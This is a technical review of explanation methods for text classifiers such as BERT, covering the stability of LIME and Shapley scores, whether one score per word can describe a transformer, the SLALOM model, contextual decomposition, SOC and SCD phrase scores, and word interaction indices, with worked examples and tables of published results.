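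Yang and colleagues found that rankings were already noticeably unstable at 20 tokens and became less stable in longer texts. They suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that a limited sample of subsets may miss many important phrases. They also warn against judging stability by the average squared difference between scores. With 25 samples, this difference rounded to 0.00 on Yelp even though the rankings had almost nothing in common.

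LIME has the same problem in principle. Ribeiro and colleagues described it as fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty in its scores that users tend to overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores settle as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and, at the default bandwidth, includes a factor of about 10^69. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 5,000 are. Researchers have since proposed many modified versions of LIME. The review *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts them by what they change and which problem they address, and treats stability and robustness as central concerns.

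Yang and colleagues' own solution is to train a second BERT-based model to predict every token's score directly from the text, which avoids sampling for each new text. They first compute the training scores by permutation sampling with 25 orders. About 5,000 training texts are enough for good accuracy. The predictor takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, and permutation sampling can refine its scores if more time is available. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the same two-stage method, again with 25 orders for the training scores.

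The predictor saves time only if it is used heavily. Scoring 5,000 Yelp reviews at 184 seconds each takes more than ten days on one graphics processor, and every new classifier needs its own set of scores. The predictor also learns any effect the padding tokens had on the original scores. Because it always returns the same scores for a given text, running it again can't show which scores are unreliable.

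## Whether one score per word can describe a transformer

More samples make LIME scores and Shapley values steadier, but they don't help if an additive explanation has the wrong form. Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers don't add up the evidence from individual words, so one number per word cannot predict their behaviour accurately.

### The argument from repeated words

An additive model computes the log-odds as

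F(t) = b + w_1(t_1) + w_2(t_2) + … + w_n(t_n)

where b is a constant and w_i(t_i) is the weight of the token t_i in position i. Suppose that b is 0 and "superb" has a weight of 1.5 everywhere. The log-odds are then 1.5 for "superb", 3 for "superb superb" and 15 for ten copies.

A transformer with one layer treats these texts differently. At the position that produces the label, attention computes weights that sum to one and uses them to average the tokens' value vectors. If the text is k copies of "superb", every copy has the same value vector v and the same weight, 1/k, so the average is

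k × (1/k) × v = v

for any k. The rest of the network receives the same input for one copy as for ten, and must give both the same log-odds, while an additive model has to keep adding.

The resulting proposition is that no choice of parameters makes a one-layer transformer equal an additive rule on all texts up to a maximum length of two or more tokens if the rule gives some token a non-zero weight in a position after the first. This leaves only constants and rules that depend on the first token alone. Extra attention heads don't help, since each computes the same kind of average. Extra layers don't help either, because if all positions enter a layer with the same vector, and this vector is the same for both text lengths, then the same is true when they leave it. The proof also covers GPT-style models, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

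*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) has a similar result for the sequences "10" and "1100". Both are half ones and half zeros, so attention without position information represents them identically, although the counts differ.

### What the CLS token changes

The proof leaves out position vectors and treats the CLS token like any other token. But BERT's input for ten copies of "superb" is CLS followed by the ten copies, so the tokens are not all identical. If attention is spread evenly, CLS has a weight of 1/2 with one copy and 1/11 with ten, so the average depends on the length of the text. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) uses a start token in this way to build transformers that compare counts.

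The same trick produces an additive model. Let each word's value vector be (w, 0), where w is its weight, and let the vector for CLS be (0, 1). For n words, even attention gives

( Σw / (n + 1), 1 / (n + 1) )

and dividing the first number by the second gives Σw. The feed-forward layer after attention has to do the division. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length there are finitely many cases, and a wide enough layer can get all of them right. The proposition is therefore correct for the simplified transformer but does not extend to one whose input always starts with CLS.

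A start token also helps in trained networks. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024, *Counting in Small Transformers*) trained one-layer models to count how often each token occurs in a sequence of ten, with a vocabulary of 32. With a start token, models with standard attention reached close to 100% accuracy even with a very small feed-forward layer. Without one, they needed at least as many hidden units as vocabulary tokens.

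In reply to the point about position vectors, Leemann and colleagues argue that a real network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than BERT's feed-forward layers could handle. This estimate seems too pessimistic, because the network needs only the average weight and the length, not a separate answer for each text. But the division is still difficult. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, to recover exact counts from numbers of the form 1/x, a feed-forward layer needs a width that grows with the length of the text. It also reports that models trained to count in short texts failed on longer ones. A transformer with a CLS token can therefore implement an additive rule, though perhaps it would not readily learn one.

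The theorem is also about the log-odds, not the label. When b is 0, the sum of the weights and their average have the same sign, so a transformer that can only average still gives every text the same label as the additive rule, though with the wrong confidence. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves more generally that transformers can decide whether token counts satisfy polynomial inequalities, of which linear inequalities are the simplest case.

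### Training on a linear rule

Leemann and colleagues also tested unmodified models, with position vectors and CLS where the design requires it. They generated texts from ten words, such as "perfect" (weight 1.5), "good" (0.6), "the" (0) and "worst" (−1.5), and drew each label at random with log-odds equal to the sum of the weights. They then gave the trained networks texts that repeated "perfect" different numbers of times. Under the labelling rule, each repetition should add 1.5 to the log-odds, which gives a straight line. Simple fully connected networks came close to this line. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output regardless of the number of repetitions, and adding layers did not help.

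In another example, a four-layer BERT gave log-odds of 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". If the scores were additive, the first two would mean that "perfect" adds nothing in second position, so "worst perfect" would also score −2.6. BERT's score of 0.0 is instead close to the average of the scores for "worst" and "perfect".

These repetitive texts, however, are very unlike the training data. The training texts averaged 15 words, and most had between 10 and 20. "Perfect" made up only a twentieth of the words, so the networks had almost no chance to learn what a long run of it should mean.

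An additive description did much better on ordinary texts from the same source. A linear model fitted to BERT's log-odds had a mean squared error of 0.26 for a one-layer BERT and 0.45 for a twelve-layer one. The true log-odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs vary by about as much, the linear model leaves 5% to 8% of their variance unexplained.

Shapley values were also wrong for the repeated words. Every "perfect" should score 1.5, but the scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Leemann and colleagues treat this as a failure of additive explanations, which is fair if the aim is to learn about the data through the model, as in drug discovery. But the scores are reasonable as a description of the classifier, which had not learned the rule. Its output hardly changed with length, so each copy received less credit in longer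 texts.

### Explaining one text at a time

The theorem does not rule out a good linear approximation near one text, which is all that LIME is meant to give. For example, if a classifier averages its words' values v_i and gives a 100-word review an output of F, deleting ten words lowers the output by Σ(v_i − F)/90, where the sum runs over the deleted words. Their leave-one-out scores add up to Σ(v_i − F)/99, which is 9% too small but accurate enough for most purposes.

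Whether an additive explanation is exact also depends on the removal rule. If a placeholder with value h replaces each missing word, the review still has 100 tokens, and each replacement lowers the output by (v_i − h)/100 regardless of which other words are replaced. An additive explanation of this averaging classifier is then exact. When attention is uneven, the additive form is only approximate, and the error can be large if a few words receive most of the attention.

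Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what LIME measures on a one-layer attention classifier where the unknown-word token replaces missing words. For long texts, a word's score is approximately

1.5 × (attention × value of the word − attention × value of the unknown-word token)

where "value" means the effect on the output after the final layer, and the result is averaged over attention heads. The linear fit therefore recovers something sensible from a model that is not linear. The proof assumes that all words in the text are different, but the formula also matched LIME's actual scores well on reviews with repeated words. It covers only one layer, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up in deeper networks.

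### Two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose an explanation with the same averaging form as attention. In SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, each token has a value v and an importance s, and the log-odds are

F(t) = Σ_i α_i v(t_i), where α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

A token's value is the log-odds it would produce as the whole text. Its importance determines its weight in the average when other tokens are present. Suppose "the" has value +1 and importance 0, and "awful" has value −3 and importance 2. "Awful" then has 88% of the weight in "the awful", and the log-odds are 0.88 × (−3) + 0.12 × 1 = −2.52. Adding the same number to every importance does not change the weights, so SLALOM fixes the sum of the importances.

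If a classifier follows this formula exactly, 2|V| − 1 runs are enough to find all the scores, where |V| is the number of distinct tokens. Running each token alone gives the values. Each remaining run combines two tokens with different values, a and b, and gives a's share of the weight:

share of a = (F(a, b) − F(b)) / (F(a) − F(b))

The difference in importance is then log(share / (1 − share)). For "the awful", the share of "awful" is (−2.52 − 1)/(−3 − 1) = 0.88, which recovers the difference of 2. A text with 20 distinct tokens therefore needs only 39 runs.

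This calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to a larger sample of outputs, typically 5,000, in one of two ways. SLALOM-eff runs the classifier on random pairs of tokens from the text and adjusts both sets of scores by gradient descent. It is fast because the inputs are so short, but the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to them in full. SLALOM-fidel deletes up to five random tokens from the full text, then alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances and the best importances for fixed values.

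SLALOM has an unexpected consequence for deletion. Removing token i lowers the output by

α_i / (1 − α_i) × (v_i − F)

so a word supports the label only if its value is higher than the output for the whole text. In a review with log-odds of +3, a mildly positive word with value +1 pulls the average down. When a single ranking is needed, Leemann and colleagues use v × exp(s), which they present as proportional to the gradient of the output. But their own derivation gives α_i(v_i − F), and dropping F can change the order and even the sign. The mildly positive word scores above zero on their formula, although removing it would make the review more positive.

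### How well SLALOM predicts a classifier

The main experiment removed up to ten random tokens from a text and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, relevance propagation, which passes importance scores back through the network. LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients also did worse than SLALOM-fidel.

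Part of this advantage may come from fitting SLALOM-fidel to deletions of one to five tokens, much like those in the test. LIME and KernelSHAP are also fitted to texts with far more words missing. A linear model fitted to the same small deletions would show how much of the gain comes from the softmax form, but Leemann and colleagues do not list one among their baselines.

Deletion tests produced much smaller differences. The table shows results for film reviews (IMDB) and restaurant reviews (Yelp), averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. A higher number means that the predicted label lost probability faster.

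| Method | IMDB: BERT | IMDB: average | Yelp: BERT | Yelp: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.901 | 0.866 | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.801 |
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.731 | 0.797 | 0.663 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.881 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.788 |

On IMDB, both versions of SLALOM are about level with KernelSHAP, and LIME falls behind only because of a poor result on GPT-2 (0.479). On Yelp, SLALOM-fidel does badly, although it predicted outputs best. Predicting the effect of a few random deletions is a different task from finding the words that matter most, and a method that is accurate when few words are deleted may be a poor guide once many are gone. The IMDB classifiers had only two layers and the Yelp classifiers six, so neither result comes from the full twelve-layer BERT.

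Values and importances appear to measure different things. Across the three IMDB models, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the word weights of a simple word-counting classifier, compared with 0.34 for the importances. The importances were expected to predict better which words human annotators had marked in Yelp reviews, but the difference was negligible (0.724 against 0.716, where 0.5 is chance).

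### Negation

SLALOM's output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. In the example classifier, "not" has log-odds of −1 and "bad" has −3. If SLALOM uses these as the words' values, its output for "not bad" must lie between −3 and −1, whatever the importances, but the classifier's actual output is +2. The recovery formula gives "not" a share of (2 + 3)/(−1 + 3) = 2.5, or 250% of the attention, and the importance would be the logarithm of a negative number.

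Fitting the scores instead of calculating them doesn't solve the problem. SLALOM comes closest to the three outputs when it gives "not" a value of 0.5 and nearly all the weight, which puts both "not bad" and "not" alone at 0.5. A linear model with the same number of free parameters matches all three exactly if it uses the leave-one-out scores. It fails only on the empty text, where it predicts −6 instead of 0. SLALOM makes no prediction for the empty text.

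A transformer can therefore depart from additivity in at least two ways: each word can count for less as more words enter the average, and one word can change what another contributes. SLALOM describes the first effect, called dilution, well. It misses the second because it gives "bad" the same value in every context, whereas BERT mixes "not" into the vector at "bad". The proof that transformers can represent SLALOM does not establish the converse. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, clauses or sentences.

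In their own case study of a BERT trained on IMDB, the negation words "never", "doesn" (from "doesn't") and "without" received strongly negative values and high importances, as did "somehow" and "however". Four small edits that added a few such words to a positive review changed its label to negative, though its meaning stayed essentially the same. The scores had revealed a real weakness in the classifier, which treated these words partly as negative in themselves. They could not show whether the classifier also treated "never" as reversing the word that follows.

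Leemann and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2025, and no later work appears to answer the theorem directly or extend SLALOM. Other research has dealt with the second kind of departure by scoring groups of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods with one score per word make both "never" and "fails" look positive. Its method adds terms for combinations such as "never fails". The paper compares this method with LIME, Shapley values and a related score on film reviews, classified by DistilBERT, and on two question-answering tasks with a larger model. On long inputs, it reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than the methods with one score per word. The tests replaced missing words with a mask token, so the gap cannot come from shortening the texts.

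## The importance of a phrase on its own

Linear models and SLALOM fail on "not bad", and one remedy is to give the phrase its own score. Adding up the scores of its words is a poor way to get that score. Leave-one-out scores count the interaction between the two words twice. Shapley values give the right total, but they do not show that "bad" by itself counts against the positive label, or that "not" reverses it.

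Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, wanted explanations that show such reversals as a tree of nested phrases, each with a score. They wanted the scores to have two properties, non-additivity and context independence.

### What a phrase score should satisfy

Non-additivity means that the score φ of a phrase p in a text x should not be the sum of its words' scores:

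φ(p, x) ≠ Σ_i φ(word i, x)

The requirement that a phrase's score differ from the sum of its words' scores is best read as ruling out methods that force the two to be equal. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients do this when a researcher scores a phrase by adding up their word scores. Taken literally, the requirement is too strong, because the two should be equal if a classifier only adds up word weights.

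Context independence means that a phrase gets the same score in any two texts x and x̃ that contain it:

φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃)

To measure the interaction between two pieces of text, we have to score each piece without the other. The interaction of "not" and "bad" is the score of the phrase minus the separate scores of its words. If we score each piece by itself, this is 2 − (−1) − (−3) = 6. If we instead use deletion scores from "not bad overall", the phrase scores 2 (deleting it takes the log-odds from 2 to 0) and the words score 5 and 3, which gives 2 − 8 = −6. This has the right size but the wrong sign, because the phrase's score contains the interaction once and subtracting both words' deletion scores removes it twice.

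This argument supports only partial context independence. It requires scoring "bad" without "not", but the rest of the review could stay. Comparing "bad overall" with "overall" gives "bad" a score of −3, which is still specific to this review. Jin and colleagues seek full independence because a phrase in their trees eventually combines with everything around it, and they want its score to stay the same throughout.

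The drawback of a fully context-independent score is that it does not depend on the sentence it is supposed to explain. "Bad" would get the same score in "not bad overall", which the classifier labels positive, and in "bad overall", which it labels negative. Jin and colleagues concede that this property makes theirs a global explanation problem, meaning that the scores describe the model's average behaviour instead of one prediction. They argue that global scores can still explain a single prediction once they are arranged in a tree.

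The reply works for the whole tree but not for a single score taken from it. At the top of the tree, the phrase is the whole text, so there is no context to ignore and the score describes this prediction. Further down, a reader can see a negative "bad" become part of a positive "not bad", which is informative about how the classifier reached its prediction, but the score for "bad" alone doesn't show this.

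### Contextual decomposition

Jin and colleagues built on a method that Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of recurrent network. Contextual decomposition runs the network on the full text and splits every hidden state h, the vector of numbers that the network passes on at each step, into two parts:

h = β + γ

Here β is the part that comes from the phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves other words. The classification layer multiplies the final state h by a weight matrix W to produce the logits. Since Wh = Wβ + Wγ, the phrase's score is Wβ.

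Each operation in the network needs a rule for carrying the two parts forward.

- Linear layer: multiply each part by the weights, so β becomes Wβ and γ becomes Wγ. The layer's constant term, the bias, stays separate for the moment.
- Product of two vectors a and b, which an LSTM uses to let one signal switch another on or off: only β_a × β_b, and the product of a phrase part with a bias, count as the phrase's. Every product that involves γ goes to the rest.
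- Activation function σ, such as tanh, which squeezes numbers into a fixed range: average the phrase's effect with and without the other words.

Leaving out the bias, which is present in all four terms, the activation rule is

β′ = ½ [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½ [σ(β) − σ(0)]

This is the Shapley value for two players, β and γ, applied to a single number inside the network.

The product rule makes the method non-additive. Suppose the example classifier computes its log-odds as −n − 3b + 6nb, where n is 1 if "not" is present and b is 1 if "bad" is present. This formula reproduces every row of the table for "not bad overall". The phrase "bad" scores −3 because only the −3b term comes from it alone, while "not bad" scores +2 because all three terms come from it.

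Murdoch and colleagues' main example is "used to be my favorite", from a restaurant review. The LSTM classifies the phrase as negative, and the four older methods they tested scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues also collected film reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, against 0.61 for gradients, 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.33 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

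However, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that the split is approximate because contributions combine non-linearly, and that the way the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions with other words adds further error.

### Why the surrounding words still matter

The activation rule contains γ, so the words around a phrase affect its score. For example, with tanh as the activation and a phrase part of 1, the new phrase part is tanh(1) = 0.76 if the other words contribute nothing (γ = 0). If they contribute 2, it is ½ [tanh(3) − tanh(2)] + ½ tanh(1) = 0.40. The new phrase part almost halves because the other words have already pushed the activation close to its limit.

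Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, changed the rules for a different reason. They wanted to apply the method to networks for images, and a direct extension of the original rules did not perform well on deep ones. Their version, agglomerative contextual decomposition or ACD, also arranges the phrases in a tree. It shares the bias b of a layer between the two parts in proportion to their size:

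β′ = Wβ + b × |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

For the activation it uses the phrase part alone, β′ = σ(β), and assigns whatever remains to the rest.

The new activation rule no longer contains γ, but the bias rule does. With Wβ = 2 and b = 1, the phrase part becomes 2.5 if the other words contribute 2, and 2.2 if they contribute 8. Jin and colleagues conclude from these formulas that neither version is context-independent.

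The new activation rule can also miss a phrase's effect. Singh and colleagues use it with ReLU, an activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the phrase part is −1 and the rest is 3, the phrase lowers the output from 3 to 2, but the rule computes its contribution as ReLU(−1), which is 0.

### Feeding in the phrase by itself

A much simpler way to ignore the context is to leave it out. In a method they call Direct Feed, Jin and colleagues run the classifier on the phrase alone and use its output as the score. In BERT, they hide every token except the phrase and CLS from attention. For the example classifier, Direct Feed gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +2 for "not bad", so it has both properties. It takes one run per phrase.

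Direct Feed is weak because it relies on how the classifier behaves on fragments. Jin and colleagues showed this by training an LSTM on ordinary film reviews plus single words with reversed labels, so that "superb" on its own was labelled negative. The LSTM was as accurate on whole reviews as before, but Direct Feed's word scores now had a correlation of −0.38 with the reference weights used to judge them. For the two methods that Jin and colleagues propose instead, the correlation stayed above 0.60.

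A classifier trained only on whole reviews may give partly arbitrary outputs for single words, as with the lone mask token that Hase and colleagues describe. Direct Feed is probably safer for a classifier whose training data include short phrases. Jin and colleagues, however, left the labelled phrases of SST-2 out of training because they needed them for testing.

### Averaging over other contexts

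Jin and colleagues' own approach keeps the phrase in a full sentence but varies its neighbours. They define the importance of a phrase independent of N neighbouring words as

φ(p) = average over sampled neighbours of [s(text with p) − s(text with p masked)]

where s is the classifier's score for the label before softmax. A language model supplies the neighbours, given the phrase and the words further away. Input marginalisation does the reverse, since it varies the word it is scoring and keeps the context. In the main experiments, Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words.

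SOC, short for Sampling and Occlusion, applies this definition directly, with padding tokens in place of the masked phrase. For K samples the score is

SOC = (1/K) Σ_k [s(phrase in context k) − s(padding in context k)]

It needs only the classifier's outputs, and 20 samples take 40 runs per phrase.

Suppose we want the SOC score of "bad" in "not bad overall", and to keep things simple we replace only the word before it. The language model proposes three words, and the classifier gives these log-odds:

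| Word before "bad" | Probability | Log-odds with "bad" | Log-odds without "bad" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.3 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| very | 0.4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| a | 0.3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

With many samples, the score approaches 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−3) = −1.6. "Bad" therefore counts against the positive label in general, although deleting it from this review gives +3. Direct Feed gives a lower score, −3, because it never pairs "bad" with "not". The phrase "not bad" keeps its negation whatever words the language model puts around it. As long as those words don't affect the classifier's output, just as "overall" doesn't, the phrase scores +2.

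SCD, or Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the same idea inside the network. It follows contextual decomposition but changes the activation rule. The researcher first runs the network on the sampled contexts and records the input h_k that each activation receives. The phrase part is then

β′ = (1/K) Σ_k [σ(h_k) − σ(h_k − β)]

so the average over many contexts replaces the γ of the actual sentence. In transformers, SCD does not split the softmax that computes attention weights. It therefore cannot credit a phrase for changing which words the network attends to, which may be part of what "not" does.

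### The language model's influence on the context

Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Extend and Explain*, object that a good language model will generate neighbours similar to the original ones, so the score still depends on the context. If the language model gave "not" a probability of 0.9 and "very" and "a" 0.05 each, the SOC score of "bad" would be +2.35, close to the leave-one-out score of +3. If "very" and "a" kept their original ratio, the score would become positive once the probability of "not" exceeded about 0.54.

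The objection resembles the one Pham and colleagues made to input marginalisation. A confident language model pushes that method's score towards zero, but pushes Jin and colleagues' score towards leave-one-out, which still measures how the classifier uses the word. A larger window leaves fewer clues to the original context, and Jin and colleagues found that their results improved as the window grew and then levelled off. Words outside the window remain unchanged, and strong evidence there can hide a phrase's effect. For long texts, Jin and colleagues suggest combining the sampling with Shapley values.

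Replacing the phrase with padding creates another problem, because masking a long phrase leaves an unfamiliar text. Jin and colleagues also considered filling the gap with sampled words, but found no evidence that it helped.

### The experiments on film reviews

The main experiments used a BERT classifier with 92% accuracy on SST-2 and an LSTM with 82%. Jin and colleagues compared each method's scores with two references. Word correlation, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced, measures how well a method's word scores correlate with the weights in a linear bag-of-words model. Such a model ignores word order and gives each word one fixed weight. Phrase correlation compares a method's phrase scores with the dataset's human sentiment ratings for those phrases.

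| Method | BERT: words | BERT: phrases | LSTM: words | LSTM: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out with padding | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Direct Feed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Contexts from the training texts | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
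| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

On BERT, SOC did best on both measures. Leave-one-out with padding differs from SOC only in keeping the original context, so the rise from 0.22 to 0.63 for words comes from sampling the context. The language model matters mostly for phrases. Sampling contexts from the training texts instead worked fairly well for words, but long phrases rarely occur twice, so the method has few contexts to average over. On the LSTM, most methods scored similarly, and Direct Feed's phrase scores were about as good as SOC's.

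GradSHAP, which combines integrated gradients with Shapley values, is additive, but its phrase correlation on BERT equals SCD's and is far above that of Direct Feed, which satisfies both properties. This somewhat weakens the case for non-additivity. However, most phrases in reviews contain no reversal, so a sum of accurate word scores can be close to the human rating for most of them. An average over all phrases is therefore a poor test of whether a method handles cases like "not bad", which motivated the non-additivity property.

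Word correlation also favours context-independent scores by design, because it compares them with the weights of a bag-of-words model, which gives "bad" the same negative weight everywhere. It therefore counts leave-one-out's score of +3 for "bad" in "not bad overall" as an error, although the score correctly describes the effect of deleting the word. A method could get a perfect correlation by returning the linear model's weights without running BERT.

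This bias may not explain the whole gap. Jin and colleagues also averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in 2,210 test reviews, which should remove much of the effect of individual contexts. Leave-one-out's correlation on BERT rose only to 0.29, while SOC's stayed at 0.63. However, this test is weaker than it appears, because averaging does not change the scores of words that occur only once.

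The phrase ratings have a different limitation, which is that they come from people and so measure plausibility. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise evaluations of this kind, using "used to be my favorite" as an example. They trained BERT on multiple-choice reading questions and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, so faithful scores would often give the question little importance, and a human judge would consider them wrong. They accept that agreement with people is some evidence, since a method that never sees human ratings can reproduce them only by drawing on the model, but they reject it as a way to rank methods.

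Jin and colleagues also asked people to rank visualisations of the scores by how much each would make them trust the model. These rankings, which again measure plausibility, gave 4 points to the best visualisation and 1 to the worst. For BERT on film reviews, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For an LSTM that identifies relations between people and organisations, SCD ranked significantly above contextual decomposition and Direct Feed (p < 10⁻⁶).

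### Where a context-independent score is the right one

Sometimes we want to know how a classifier treats a word in general. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used SOC on BERT classifiers trained to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. They averaged each word's SOC scores over the test posts. The 20 words that counted most towards "hate" included names of groups, such as "muslim" and "mexican", as well as slurs. A classifier like this can flag a harmless news report because it mentions one of these groups.

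Kennedy and colleagues then trained the classifier again with a penalty on the squared SOC scores of 25 group names:

training loss = usual loss + α × Σ (SOC score of each group name)²

The table compares this with a penalty on simple occlusion scores and with removing the names from the texts. The news articles all mention one of the groups, and Kennedy and colleagues assume that none of the articles is hate speech. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged.

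| Training | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With α = 1, the SOC penalty reduced false alarms about as much as removing the names did, and the classifier kept more of its ability to detect hate speech. Kennedy and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty discourages the classifier from treating a name as evidence by itself but still lets it use the name in combination with other words. The differences in F1 are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they only weakly support this explanation. The drop in false alarms is stronger evidence that the SOC scores describe something real in the classifier, because lowering them changed its behaviour in the expected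 direction.

SOC did less well at finding the evidence for a label in one long document. Stremmel and colleagues applied it to a classifier that assigns diagnoses to hospital discharge summaries, and compared it with their own method, which hides random ten-token blocks and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. Two doctors judged 400 blocks from each method without knowing which method had chosen them. They found 72 and 75 of the blocks from random masking informative, compared with 41 and 45 from SOC and 7 and 10 chosen at random. SOC took 17.8 hours per document and random masking took 0.9 hours. With 20 samples instead of the study's 100, SOC would take about a fifth of the time, but its running time would still grow with the length of the document.

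### Contextual decomposition for transformers

The original rules do not cover self-attention, in which each position compares its own query vector with the key vectors of all positions to decide how much to take from each. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, added rules for it that work for both BERT and GPT models. They split the queries, the keys and the value vectors that attention averages into phrase and rest parts, and then compute

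β_weights = softmax(β_query · β_key / √d)

β_output = β_weights × β_value

where d is the length of the key vectors. Everything else goes to the rest.

In BERT's first layer, these rules give every position the same weight when computing the phrase's contribution to CLS. CLS is not part of the phrase, so its query has no phrase part, and the softmax is taken over a row of zeros. In a text of four tokens, "bad" contributes a quarter of its value vector to CLS, even if CLS actually gives it 70% of the attention. In a text of 100 tokens, it contributes one hundredth. The phrase part therefore depends on the length of the text, so this version is not context-independent either.

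Hsu and colleagues used the method to find circuits, the small sets of attention heads mostly responsible for a model's performance on a task such as working out which of two people received a gift. On three such tasks, the method's average score for recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand was 97%, where 50% is chance. It took seconds, while an earlier method took hours. This is good evidence that the rules track which parts of a network matter, but the study did not test phrase scores, so it does not establish that the rules give "not bad" the right score.

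Other decompositions of transformers have neither of Jin and colleagues' properties. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and carries these parts through all of BERT's layers and the classification layer. It keeps the attention weights that BERT computed for the actual sentence, and replaces each activation function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output for the same input. If two tokens contribute 1 and 2 to the input of an activation function that turns 3 into 2.4, their parts become 0.8 and 1.6. The biases are also divided among the parts, so the parts sum to the logit. A phrase's score is therefore the sum of its tokens' scores, and it applies only to that sentence.

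Holding the attention weights fixed makes such a sum possible, but it leaves out part of a word's effect. If "not" works by changing how much attention "bad" receives, the credit for that change goes to "bad". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three related methods for dividing up a logit. Two of them, ALTI-Logit and layer-wise relevance propagation, also hold the attention weights fixed. The third, AttnLRP, splits the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, and passes the weight's half back to the words that determined the weight. "Not" can then receive credit for redirecting attention, although the result is still one score per token.

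## Interactions between words and trees of spans

Sampling methods such as SOC can show that "not bad" counts for the positive label and "bad" against it, but the reader must still work out how much of the classifier's output depends on "not" and "bad" occurring together. An interaction score measures this directly.

### Measuring an interaction

Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. The interaction of words i and j, with the words in T also present, is

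Δ_ij(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

For "not" and "bad" with no other words, this again gives 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. If the classifier only added up the words' separate effects, the result would be 0.

An interaction can depend on the rest of the text. The Shapley interaction index therefore averages it over every set T of other words, in much the same way as a Shapley value averages the effect of one word. For a text of n words it is

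I_ij = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δ_ij(T)

For "not" and "bad" in "not bad overall", T is either empty or contains "overall", and each case has a weight of one half. The interaction is 6 in both cases, so the index for the pair is 6. The index for either word paired with "overall" is 0.

The redundant words "great" and "superb" have log-odds of 3 each and 3.2 together, so their interaction is 3.2 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2.8. A negative interaction often indicates redundancy, but the sign depends on the label. For the negative label, the log-odds change sign and the same two words have an interaction of +2.8. Readers therefore also need the words' separate scores to interpret the interaction.

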